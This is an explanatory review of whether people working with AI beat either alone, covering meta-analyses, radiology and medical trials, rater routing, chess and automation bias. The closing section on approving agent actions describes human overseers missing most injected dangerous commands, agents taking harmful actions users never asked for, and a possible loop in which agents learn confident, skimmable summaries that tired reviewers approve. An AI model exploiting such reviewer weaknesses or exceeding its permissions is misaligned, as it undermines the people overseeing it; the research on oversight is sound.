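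The thresholds also apply only when error can be measured in a single way. Amin and colleagues derive them for numerical estimates judged by squared error, so a hospital deciding whether to operate can't directly plug in its error rate. Two patients who fear a missed cancer to different degrees would also measure error differently. The split between new information and misuse applies more widely than the formulas, and the general pattern of the three stages is a better guide than the exact numbers.

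Whether the doctor remains useful depends mostly on how much of her information the machine can never get. It follows from the error formulas that the machine alone beats the pair only if it has more than half of her clues. If at least half are permanently unavailable to it, she remains useful however good it becomes, even if she keeps double counting the rest. Suppose overlap is 0.25 and the machine has used every clue available to it at *m* = 2. Its error is 0.333, and the doctor's with its advice is 0.313. In the model, automation is inevitable only if the machine's pool of clues is large enough and includes most of what the person knows.

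In the radiology experiment, radiologists made better diagnoses when they had the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have. This is good evidence that people can hold useful information that a machine lacks. However, the AI lacked the history because privacy rules and practical difficulties make such records hard to collect for training, and a hospital could now give the same notes to a language model. A machine can eventually read most of what a doctor can write down. The doctor's lasting advantage is more likely to be in gathering new information, by examining the patient or asking a question nobody had thought to ask. That may make her indispensable as an observer, as the psychiatrists were in Meehl's tradition, without making her better than the machine at judging what the observations mean.

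### Whether complementarity is the right measure

Some philosophers think researchers expect too much of complementarity. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, object that it only compares the pair with its members. If a person is right 55% of the time, a machine 60% and the pair 65%, the pair has achieved complementarity but is still wrong 35% of the time. Complementarity is impossible with a perfect machine, yet a patient has every reason to accept a diagnosis from a doctor who simply passes on that machine's answer. People can also establish complementarity only once they know the correct answers, but a patient has to decide whether to believe a diagnosis before then.

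Ferrario and colleagues would ask instead whether the whole process is reliable, meaning that it usually gives good answers for the kind of case at hand. They would count a record of complementarity as one piece of evidence, along with whether the method meets the standards of its field and whether the organisation trains its staff, monitors errors and retests the system after updates. On this view, someone affected by a decision can be justified in accepting it even if the pair is no more accurate than the machine alone.

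Ferrario and colleagues also calculate the net gain from working together by subtracting the burden of the interaction from the reduction in error, using a conversion rate that the institution must choose and defend. In one of their examples, a forensic laboratory uses a program to compare the voices on robbery calls with those in interviews of suspects. The examiner and the program are both accurate and usually agree, so working together improves the results only slightly. Each extra round of checking takes the examiner's time, delays other cases and has to be documented well enough to survive cross-examination. The laboratory may reasonably decide that a small gain in accuracy is not worth a backlog in the courts.

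The criticism is right that complementarity does not by itself make a decision trustworthy, but the pair still needs to be compared with the better of the two working alone. A pair that is right 95% of the time may be reliable by any reasonable standard, but if the machine alone would be right 98% of the time, the human review causes three extra errors in every 100 cases. An employer can defend those errors if the review provides something else, such as a fair hearing, but not on the grounds that it improves accuracy.

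### What an employer would have to measure

To find out whether a person and a machine together do better than either alone, an employer needs to record the machine's answer, the person's answer before she sees it, the final decision and, later, the correct answer. The employer can then compare the accuracy of the person, the machine and the pair, and count how often the person was right when she overruled the machine.

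If the pair does not beat the machine, either the worker has nothing to add or she is combining the information badly. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, show how to tell which. The employer trains one statistical model to predict the correct answer from the machine's output alone, and another to predict it from the machine's output and the worker's first answer. If the second model does not lead to better decisions on new cases, the worker's answers contain nothing useful that the machine's output lacks, and better teamwork will not help. If it does lead to better decisions, but the actual pair does not match them, the worker is misusing the information. The employer could then train her, change what she sees, or let the statistical model combine the two answers.

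Guo and colleagues applied this kind of analysis to people trying to spot fake videos. The machine's predictions contained about 65% of the useful information available, and people's own answers contained about 15%. The decisions people made after seeing the predictions contained only about 30%, so they left out more than half of the useful information in the predictions.

They also tested whether a machine's advice helps people more when it uses information that is new to them. They built two programs that predicted house prices about equally well, and gave one of them two extra facts that the 421 participants could not interpret. That program reduced participants' average error by only 6.2 percentage points, compared with 6.0 for the other. When the screen also highlighted where the program's information was new to people, the reduction was 6.9 points, against 6.0 with no explanation. An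 ordinary explanation of how each fact had affected the prediction did not help. The results support the idea that people need to know which part of the advice is new, but the experiment was designed to make complementarity possible, so it does not show how often workplaces could achieve it.

These measurements miss anything that isn't in the person's recorded answer. A yes or no leaves out most of what she knows, so the employer should also ask for a probability and her reasons. The main assumption behind the *V*(*x*) method is that a person's accuracy depends only on the probability she sees. Amin and colleagues point out that this assumption usually fails when she and the machine share evidence. When it fails, results from an old machine may be a poor guide to a new one, so the employer should repeat the measurements when it changes the machine.

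Small workplaces may never collect enough cases to tell whether a reviewer improves on the machine. If she overrules it in 5% of cases, 1,000 cases yield 50 overrides. If she is right in 30 of them, her true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 74%, so she could still be wrong more often than right. The employer would need about 4,000 cases at the same rate to be reasonably confident that she is improving on the machine, and by then the supplier may have replaced the model.

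## What experiments show when the machine is the stronger partner

A single workplace may never have enough overrides to show whether its reviewers improve on the machine, but researchers can pool the results of many experiments. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People usually cite it for the claim that human-AI pairs do worse than the better partner alone. Later experiments have tested the claim on stronger models.

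### A meta-analysis of 106 experiments

Vaccaro and colleagues started with 5,126 papers and kept the 74 that measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. These papers described 106 experiments, many of which tested several arrangements, so they supplied 370 comparisons.

The experiments scored performance in different units, such as accuracy or average error, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted every difference to a common scale, Hedges' *g*. It divides the difference between two average scores by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary, and corrects for small samples. If scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of −0.23 means the pairs scored 2.3 points lower on average.

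| Comparison | Average *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Pair against the better partner, all experiments | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| … where people were stronger than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| … where the AI was stronger than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| … where people chose between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
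| … where people created something open-ended | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

People usually did better at the task with AI than without it, but on average the pairs did not beat both the person and the AI working alone. The result depended heavily on which partner was stronger. Pairs tended to beat both partners when people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI when it was better than people. Campagner and colleagues found the same pattern in their seven medical studies.

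In one of the papers, researchers tested people on two tasks, using the same screen design, the same pool of participants and an AI that was right 73% of the time on both. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. People identifying birds in photographs were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Compared with accepting all of the AI's answers, people working with it got about 4 fewer answers right per 100 reviews and about 17 more per 100 birds.

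Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. A simpler explanation may be that a person made the final decision in more than 95% of the arrangements they studied. Someone who trusts herself too much loses little if she is the stronger partner and a lot if she is the weaker one, even if she judges the AI equally badly in both cases. An experiment could separate the two explanations by sometimes letting the AI decide after seeing the person's answer, but researchers had rarely tried this.

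Two popular remedies, having the AI explain its answer and having it display its confidence, made no significant difference to how well pairs did. Neither did whether the people were experts. This is discouraging for employers who hope to fix a weak partnership by adding explanations, although a particular explanation may still help in a particular job.

The meta-analysis has much less evidence on open-ended work, which supplied only about 10% of the comparisons. The average effect for this work was positive, and significantly better than for choices between fixed options, but the true effect could still be zero. The three experiments that divided the task in advance averaged +0.22, with a confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.87, which is compatible with a serious loss or a large gain.

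The results also varied far more than chance would explain, so the average poorly predicts the result in any one workplace. Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that journals had favoured studies in which AI helped people, which may have inflated the figure of +0.64, but they found no such signs for the comparison with the better partner. They stopped collecting studies in mid-2023, so none of the AI tested was close to the models that employers can buy now.

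### Professionals with 13 language models

In the meta-analysis, partnership looked most promising for open-ended work. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, tested this kind of work by randomly assigning over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers either one of 13 language models or no AI. They then did tasks such as revising a financial report or evaluating a supplier's contract, which took about 26 minutes on average. People with more than five years' experience in the same profession graded the results out of 7.

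Participants with any of the models earned their basic pay 81% faster than without AI, and their average grade rose from 3.32 to 3.91. To measure how much people added to the models, Merali also had the graders mark answers the models had produced alone, for tasks that required no outside software.

On these tasks, people without AI scored 3.52 on average. The models' own scores rose by about half a point with every tenfold increase in training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model), and the best models scored above 6. But people who used the models scored about 4.35 whichever model they had. That was up to a point higher than the weak models scored alone (3.3 to 3.7), but about 0.7 to 1.7 points lower than the strongest models scored alone (5 to 6).

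This makes the meta-analysis's encouraging result for open-ended work seem less likely to last. People may have added value in those earlier experiments mainly because the AI wrote poorly.

Merali's payment scheme could explain part of the result. Participants received $15 for an acceptable task and another $15 if it earned a grade of at least 5, so they had no financial reason to turn a 5 into a 6. They used better models to save time instead, finishing about 8% faster with each year of model progress. But the bonus cannot easily explain why the average stayed below 5, because someone who pasted in an unedited answer from one of the best models would probably have earned it with almost no work.

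The participants may also have been weaker than typical professionals. Merali recruited most of them through Prolific, as Agarwal and colleagues did their fact-checkers. He screened out about 90% of applicants, and nearly half of those who remained had at least five years' experience, but this was self-reported, and graders rated their unaided work poorly. A consultant with a reputation to protect might be better at recognising a good draft and leaving it alone. But if Merali is right that people struggle to improve work well above their own standard, using better professionals would only delay the problem until models improved further.

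The chat window is a more promising explanation for the spoiled drafts. Participants could exchange only text with the model. If someone pasted in half the task, or asked for help with one paragraph, she would never have seen the answer that earned a 6 when the model had the whole task. The problem would have arisen before she edited anything. An employer could fix that by giving the model the complete file, but training staff to edit less would not help.

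The flat line is also less certain than it looks. Each model had only about 40 users on average, so Merali could have missed a modest improvement from one model to the next. But if participants' work had improved as steeply as the models themselves, he could hardly have missed it.

### Human and AI raters

AI companies pay people to judge their models' output, such as whether an answer is true or a conversation is deceptive. Two studies in 2026 tested whether combining human ratings with a model's makes these judgements more accurate.

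In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, more than 420 people and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered questions about science, long texts, facts and deception. On the 952 test questions, the model was right 68.9% of the time and the human raters' majority answer 49.9% of the time. The best rule for choosing between them raised accuracy to 69.3%, about four more correct answers than the model alone. The researchers estimate that a study of this size had a 5.4% chance of detecting such a small gain, so the true gain may be zero.

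The human raters were so much weaker than the model that there was little to gain from combining the two. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) chose tasks on which humans and the model were more evenly matched. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was safe. Committees of three people were right on 62.5% of the questions, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet on 65.3%. On 12.7% of all questions, the committee was right and Sonnet was wrong. A perfect router, which picks the right answer whenever either side has it, would therefore be right on 78.0%.

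Shi and colleagues tried to capture this gain in 260 combinations of tasks, models, confidence measures and types of assistance. For each combination, they reported the routing rule that did best on the test questions, which overstates how well routing works. Even so, accuracy was on average 0.3 points lower than using the better of the two sources for every question. Some combinations improved accuracy, but none of the methods did so reliably.

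A perfect router is a generous standard because it benefits from lucky guesses. If every question had two possible answers and people answered by coin toss, they would be right on half of Sonnet's errors, and a perfect router would reach about 83%. Real questions often have more than two answers, so the comparison is rough, but it shows that part of the 12.7% may be luck that no router could predict. The same caution applies to Shi and colleagues' finding that pairing a model with people gave a higher ceiling than pairing Sonnet with Google's Gemini, because some of the differences between people's mistakes and models' mistakes come from guessing.

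### Why routing by confidence failed

A router can use a model's confidence only if the model tends to be less confident when it is wrong. One way to measure this is to repeatedly pick a right answer and a wrong answer at random and count how often the right one has the higher confidence. Uninformative confidence would score 50%. Shi and colleagues measured 73% for Sonnet's stated confidence and 68% for Gemini's. The amount of agreement within a human committee scored 64%. On the deception questions in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, GPT-5-mini's confidence was no better than chance.

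Calibration doesn't solve this problem. Suppose a model is right on 70% of questions and assigns 70% confidence to every one of them. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but a router can't use it to choose which questions to send to a person. Adjusting the scores against past results can correct a model that is generally too confident, but it can't separate right answers from wrong ones if the original scores didn't.

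People working alone were also worse than GPT-5-mini on the questions it was least confident about, answering 28.4% correctly compared with the model's 37.7%. Sending all of those questions to people would have produced about 9 fewer correct answers per 100. The fact-checking experiment had a better result because people outperformed GPT-4o on the statements it was unsure about. In the rater study, the best learned rules left between 93% and 99% of the questions to the model.

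Choosing which questions to send to people by type might work better than choosing by confidence. The raters were good at noticing familiar patterns of fraud and manipulation, while the model was better at detecting technical threats. Shi and colleagues tried a router that used each question's content and the first study's findings about people's strengths. It caught more of the model's errors than one measure of confidence did, but it also replaced more of the model's correct answers.

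Helping the raters had a similar drawback. When Shi and colleagues showed raters three candidate answers from Sonnet, the committees' overall accuracy barely changed, but they were right on 20.6% of the questions Sonnet got wrong, down from 36.7%. When people repeat the model's mistakes, a router gains less by sending questions to them.

All the raters in both studies were members of the public recruited online. Specialists might have knowledge the model lacks on exactly the questions it is likely to get wrong.

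### Radiologists with an X-ray program

Agarwal and colleagues tested whether AI predictions make radiologists more accurate. They gave 227 professional radiologists chest X-rays from 324 past patients, along with the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both, or neither. The AI, trained on about 250,000 X-rays, was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but its predictions did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average.

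With AI, the radiologists' estimates moved about 18% closer to its predictions. This made them more accurate when the AI was confident that a patient did not have a condition and less accurate when the AI was unsure, and the two effects cancelled out. The radiologists also took about 4% longer with the AI. The clinical history, by contrast, reduced the average error by 4%.

A statistical model that combined the radiologist's estimate with the AI's was more accurate than the AI alone and than 86% of the radiologists. The radiologists did not achieve this when they combined the two themselves, mainly for the reasons identified in Agarwal and colleagues' analysis of double counting.

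Agarwal and colleagues then calculated the best way to assign cases for one finding, a cloudy area in the lung. If missing it is serious enough, radiologists should read about half of the cases, most of them without seeing the AI's prediction. This would reduce serious mistakes while saving almost half of the $10 that a radiologist's reading costs. The result supports dividing the cases between radiologists and AI, but it leaves radiologists with much more work than people would have had in the fact-checking projection for GPT-5.6 Sol.

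The AI in the experiment dates from 2019, so a current system might leave radiologists less to contribute. Agarwal and colleagues also defined the correct answer as the average opinion of five specialists who had seen the clinical history. If all five made the same mistake, a program that avoided it would have scored lower.

Averages can hide radiologists who work well with AI. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) reanalysed the data for a wider set of 15 findings, and accuracy was 90.1% without AI and 90.6% with it. Radiologists who were less accurate by themselves tended to gain more. Among radiologists of similar ability, those whose confidence was closer to their accuracy also tended to gain more. A hospital might therefore choose which radiologists get the AI, or teach its staff how often they are wrong. However, the link between gains and how well confidence matched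 accuracy was weaker and no longer statistically significant when radiologists had the clinical history, as they normally do at work.

### Overrides in hospitals, courts and hiring

Experiments usually last a few hours, so they can't show how people treat a machine after a year of working with it. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists while a hospital system introduced a program that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Over more than 100,000 scans, the radiologists agreed with the program 97% of the time when it found no clot and 84% of the time when it flagged one. They rejected 30% of its flags at first, but only 12% by the second year.

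Each radiologist read nearly twice as many scans per month, and patient deaths did not change. The radiologists may have overridden the program less often because they learned that it was usually right, or because they stopped checking its flags carefully. A modest change in the number of missed clots or false alarms might not affect deaths, so a hospital would have to compare the overrides with a later, independent diagnosis to find out which. Some radiologists rejected half the flags and others almost none. Unless their patients were very different, they can't all have been using the program well.

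In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied judges who could override an algorithm's advice on whether to release a defendant before trial. Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, so the economists compared judges who received similar cases more or less at random. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random choices. The other 10% did better, apparently because they used relevant information that the algorithm lacked.

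If those results hold elsewhere, an employer could track how each person's overrides turn out and let only those who override well keep doing so, rather than setting one rule for everyone. This works only if each person overrides often enough for the employer to tell skill from luck.

Managers also lost accuracy when they overrode a hiring test. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 companies that used the test to rank applicants for service jobs. Managers who more often chose a lower-ranked applicant over a higher-ranked one ended up with employees who left sooner. These managers may have been looking for qualities other than likelihood of staying, but the study found no sign that their exceptions led to more productive staff.

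### Doctors with language models

The older trials of doctors and language models used GPT-4. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* summarises two of them. In one, 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. Those with GPT-4 scored 76% and those with only conventional resources scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. In the other, 92 doctors decided how to manage patients. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher but took about two minutes longer per case.

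A trial with GPT-5 found a much larger benefit, but doctors using the model still did far worse than the model alone. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) gave difficult written cases to 97 doctors, most of them kidney specialists, and let them name up to three diagnoses. Doctors without AI included the right diagnosis in 37.2% of cases, doctors with GPT-5 in 57.5%, and GPT-5 alone in 77.1%.

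The doctors with AI answered each case before they saw its suggestion, so the researchers could trace the source of the 20-point loss. In 178 answers, the doctor was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right. The doctors corrected only 85 of these. Of the 69 answers that were right at first, only one became wrong after a bad suggestion. Nearly all the loss therefore came from doctors rejecting good advice.

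The comparison is harder to interpret because the doctors in the AI group did worse even before they saw any advice. They were right in 25.4% of cases, compared with 37.2% for doctors who never received advice. The groups may have differed by chance, or the doctors in the AI group may have tried less hard because they knew help was coming. If staff also try less hard on their first answers when they expect help, an employer who measures the benefit of AI by comparing their first and final answers could overestimate it.

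A better procedure can close much of the gap. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) built a version of GPT-4 that assessed a case itself, compared its assessment with the doctor's and commented on where they disagreed. Doctors scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they used the AI after assessing the case themselves, and 85% when they could use it from the start. GPT-4 alone scored 87% in the paper's results (the abstract gives 90%). The difference between the pairs and the AI could be due to chance, particularly because the researchers graded only 30 of the AI's own answers.

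This is one of the best results for partnership with a strong model, since doctors working with the AI did about as well as the AI alone, though no better. In the version where doctors answered first, the researchers had told the AI to assess the case independently. Its assessment still seemed to follow what the doctor had written, which would make it of little use as a second opinion.

Training may help as well. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a trial in a poorer country in which doctors who took a course on using AI scored 71.4% with its help, compared with 42.6% for doctors without it. Across health care, human-AI teams seem to rarely outperform both the human alone and the AI alone. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis of 52 studies in which they did so less often than expected. Teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside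 their own assessment than when one side handed its work to the other.

Written cases favour the machine, because someone has already collected the relevant facts and removed the distractions. Bentegeac and colleagues also cite a review in which language models beat people in only a third of direct comparisons, and less often when the tasks were realistic and the clinicians experienced. A hospital therefore can't assume that GPT-5 would keep its 20-point lead with real patients, although models have improved since many of those studies.

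Trials with real patients are rarer. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, studied 103 clinical officers in Kenya, who treat patients after a three-year diploma. About half of them, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that checked their notes during each consultation. Among more than 9,300 patients, treatment failed within two weeks for 2.2% in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. When the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate favoured the AI but was compatible with no effect.

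The clinicians with AI kept better notes and more often recorded an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. Treatment succeeded for about 98% of patients in both groups, which left little room for these improvements to affect the main result. A panel of experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which the AI had raised its most serious alert, and rated about 92% of its advice as entirely or mostly safe and appropriate. But the clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel thought the clinicians' response was justified in only 28% of cases. The trial had no group that relied on AI alone, so it can't show how patients would have fared if clinicians had followed all of the AI's advice.

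### Human-computer chess teams

Chess has the longest record of people working with machines stronger than themselves. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The following year Kasparov helped introduce a form of the game in which each player could consult a computer, and organisers later held "freestyle" tournaments open to people, programs and any combination of the two.

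Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won a freestyle chess tournament in 2005 with three ordinary computers. They finished ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. In a 2010 essay, *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov credited their process. He wrote that their skill at directing their programs to examine particular positions more deeply mattered more than their own strength as players. At a freestyle event in 2014, teams of people and programs won 53 games and programs playing alone won 42.

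For years after computers overtook the world champion, a person working with a computer could still play better than the computer alone. This is the best historical evidence against the idea that a person becomes useless as soon as the machine is better. But chess programs eventually became so strong that a grandmaster who overrules one during a normal game is almost always making a mistake. In correspondence chess, where players may use programs and have days to think about a move, nearly all top-level games now end in draws. A skilled person may still find an occasional improvement, but it rarely changes the result.

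In chess, both partners could see the whole board, so the human player had no information that the program lacked. She contributed skill in directing the search, which programs could also acquire. Chess is therefore a better guide to jobs where everything relevant is already in the file than to jobs where people gather new information.

### An experiment for current models

None of these experiments compares a leading model of late 2026 with experienced staff who use it in their own jobs. Many, including the Swedish mammography trial, also lack a group in which the AI works alone. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Vaccaro recommends that organisations run randomised experiments comparing people alone, AI alone and both together, because organisations tend to overestimate how well their existing arrangements work.

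An insurer could run a suitable experiment by assigning incoming claims at random to five groups:

| Group | Who gathers new information | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Staff alone | Staff | Staff |
| AI alone | AI, by writing to the claimant | AI |
| Partnership | Staff and AI | Staff, after seeing the AI's answer |
| Divided cases | Whoever receives the claim | Staff or AI, by a tested routing rule |
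| Staff as observers | Staff | AI, after reading their notes |

The last group would show whether people contribute judgement or only information. If the AI did as well with the assessors' notes as the assessors did with the AI's advice, the insurer would still need people to talk to claimants, but not to overrule the AI.

To avoid the weaknesses of Merali's experiment, the insurer would give the AI the complete file and reward staff for every correct decision, with no quality threshold above which better work earned nothing extra. It would let them practise with the AI for several weeks and use the best available procedure, such as Everett and colleagues' comparison of the two assessments. Independent experts would then judge the decisions without knowing who had made them, using any facts that emerged later. For decisions too serious to leave to a machine, such as treating a patient, researchers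 could record and grade the AI's answer without acting on it.

The experiment would have to be large. If the AI alone were right on 95% of claims and the partnership on 96%, the insurer would need about 6,700 claims in each of those groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need fewer if it also recorded what the AI would have decided on each claim in the partnership group, because the partnership can do better or worse than the AI alone only on claims where staff changed the AI's answer.

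If the partnership beat both the AI alone and the divided cases, that would show its advocates are right about that job and that model. To learn whether the advantage lasts, the insurer would have to repeat the experiment with the same staff when the next model arrives.

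## Whether reviewers notice the machine's mistakes

An employer who has people check a strong machine mainly wants them to catch its rare mistakes. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) explained why they would be badly prepared to do so. She wrote about industrial plants and aircraft, where engineers automated whatever they could. Operators kept the tasks nobody knew how to automate, and also had to watch the machine and take over when it failed.

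Taking over from the machine requires more skill than running the plant normally, because something has already gone wrong. But an operator who has watched a machine control the plant for years has had little practice at controlling it herself. Manual operators sometimes came in up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but someone answering an alarm has no time for that. Bainbridge also reported a worry that automated plants were relying on skills their operators had learned by running plants by hand, which later generations would not have.

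Bainbridge also pointed out, decades before Green did, that operators have to judge a computer their employer installed because it makes better decisions than they do. She called this "an impossible task".

Bainbridge's argument applies only partly to office work. Insurance assessors rarely have to act within seconds, and they make a decision on every claim instead of watching a dial that hardly moves. Making these decisions may keep them busier without keeping them attentive. Plant managers tried to hold operators' attention by making them write down readings, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

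### Why reviewers miss mistakes

Attention fades when mistakes are rare. Bainbridge cited research from 1950 showing that even highly motivated people can keep watching a display for only about half an hour when little happens on it. She concluded that an automatic alarm has to monitor the display instead, and then asked who would notice if the alarm stopped working.

An attentive reviewer may still let the machine's answer anchor her own judgment. This is one source of automation bias, which researchers first described in aviation. In an experiment Sánchez describes, 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.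 Boredom probably doesn't explain the drop, since there were only 50 mammograms and the mistakes were frequent. However, the researchers made up the suggestions, and a real program's mistakes might be easier or harder to spot.

Sometimes reviewers cannot see a mistake because the machine doesn't show it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of AI agents mishandling people's files. In 31 of them, the agent asked for approval but gave the user little to judge by, such as a command without its effect on the files. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains, and even an alert expert would miss the danger without opening the script.

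Skills decay when people don't use them. A reviewer usually needs to know how to do the work herself to see that the machine has done it badly.

A remedy for one of these problems may do nothing for another. A break can help a reviewer who is tired, but not one who doesn't know what is in the script.

### The heart-sound experiment

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (*npj Digital Medicine*, November 2026), Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested whether physicians notice when an AI they are using gets worse. The 48 participants listened to 40 recordings of heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests. They had edited its recommendations to get steadily worse, with nine correct for the first ten recordings, six for the next ten,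 five for the third ten and none for the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that something was broken.

Half the physicians, chosen at random, saw the AI's recommendation before they listened. The other half had to classify the sound themselves first and could change their answer after seeing the recommendation.

The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block the AI was wrong every time and there were only two possible answers, so the physicians caught 58% of its mistakes, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

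The physicians also did worse than the AI when it was working well, scoring 81% against its 90%. They must have rejected almost 10% of its correct answers in that block, or more if they caught any of its mistakes. Yet the same group accepted too many wrong answers when the AI was faulty. The doctors in the GPT-5 trial lost accuracy mainly by rejecting good advice, and this experiment shows that such doctors may still fail to protect patients from bad advice.

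After the experiment, only 6 of the 48 physicians (12.5%) said without being prompted that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 said it had got worse. With so few participants, the share of similar physicians who would mention the decline unprompted could plausibly be from 6% to 25%.

Making physicians judge the sounds before seeing the AI's answers did not help. In the last block, those who had judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for the others, though a gap this size between groups of 24 could be due to chance. The initial answers of those who judged first stayed about as accurate as before, so they could still classify the sounds, but they abandoned correct answers after seeing the AI's.

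Their confidence in those initial answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the physicians doubted themselves instead of the machine because they had heard that it was 96% accurate. This was reasonable at first, since someone who disagrees with such an accurate machine is usually wrong, but a long run of disagreements should have made them suspicious of it. However, the published procedure includes no step in which they learned the correct answers, and without those it is hard for a physician to tell whether the machine is wrong or they have misheard.

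The results may not carry over to experienced doctors. The participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 doctors still in supervised training and 11 experienced physicians. Experience made no measurable difference, but 11 people are too few to rule one out. The participants also had no patient in front of them and no other test results.

The failure was also artificial, since a real AI is unlikely to go from 90% right to always wrong within 40 cases. A subtler decline might be even harder to notice. The mismatched pictures could have affected how people responded to the AI in the last block, though they did not make the physicians' initial answers less accurate. Because the AI was wrong on 20 of the 40 recordings, the experiment is better evidence of whether people defer to an AI than of whether they notice rare mistakes.

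A hospital could detect this kind of decline more easily than any of its doctors could. If it tested the AI every week on 50 recordings with known diagnoses, it would expect about 5 errors from a system that was 90% accurate and 20 from one that had dropped to 60%. Schlicker and colleagues likewise recommend that hospitals and developers monitor the system, since doctors treat patients one at a time and under pressure. Such monitoring would not catch the occasional mistakes of a system working as well as usual, so it can't replace the review of individual cases.

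### Approving an AI agent's actions

People who use AI agents often have to approve each step, such as running a command or changing a file, before the agent takes it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that reviewing these steps damages the abilities it requires ("oversight degrades the overseer"). The user has to get her own job done while following the agent's plan and judging the risks of every step. After many harmless requests, she stops reading them closely, which developers call approval fatigue. As the agent does more of the work, she also understands the project less and judges later requests less well.

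Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers treat approval as a sign of success and train their agents on it, the agents may learn to produce confident, easily skimmed summaries because tired reviewers approve them. They do not show that this has happened.

They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns a page for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as its plan unfolds, and that agents are changing too fast for people to keep up. But some users do seem to be adapting. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites data from the AI company Anthropic suggesting that experienced users let agents act without approval more often but also interrupt them more often. These users have moved from being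 in the loop, where they approve actions, to being on it, where they monitor the agent and can step in. Interrupting more often doesn't necessarily mean that they interrupt at the right moments.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests. Most commands are harmless, so this rate alone does not show that users are careless. It does not show that they trust the agent either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that people may keep approving requests out of habit or fatigue, or because they need to get on with their work.

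To find out how many dangerous commands people would stop, Anthropic had an outside firm recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding exercise. In each session, one request on the screen was replaced by one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

Fatigue explains only part of why testers missed dangerous commands. They caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. They may have missed so many even at the start because they had never expected the requests to matter.

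The testers would also have added very little as a second check. They stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that the automated check let through, so using both would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. Anthropic did not report how often the automated check blocked harmless commands in this experiment, so the comparison covers only catch rates.

Real developers might be more careful than the testers, who were not working on their own code and had little to lose if a command did damage. Anthropic was also promoting the automated check, which it was about to make the default for most users. It also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. The AI took a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the sessions where users approved actions themselves, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users chose which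 mode to use, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

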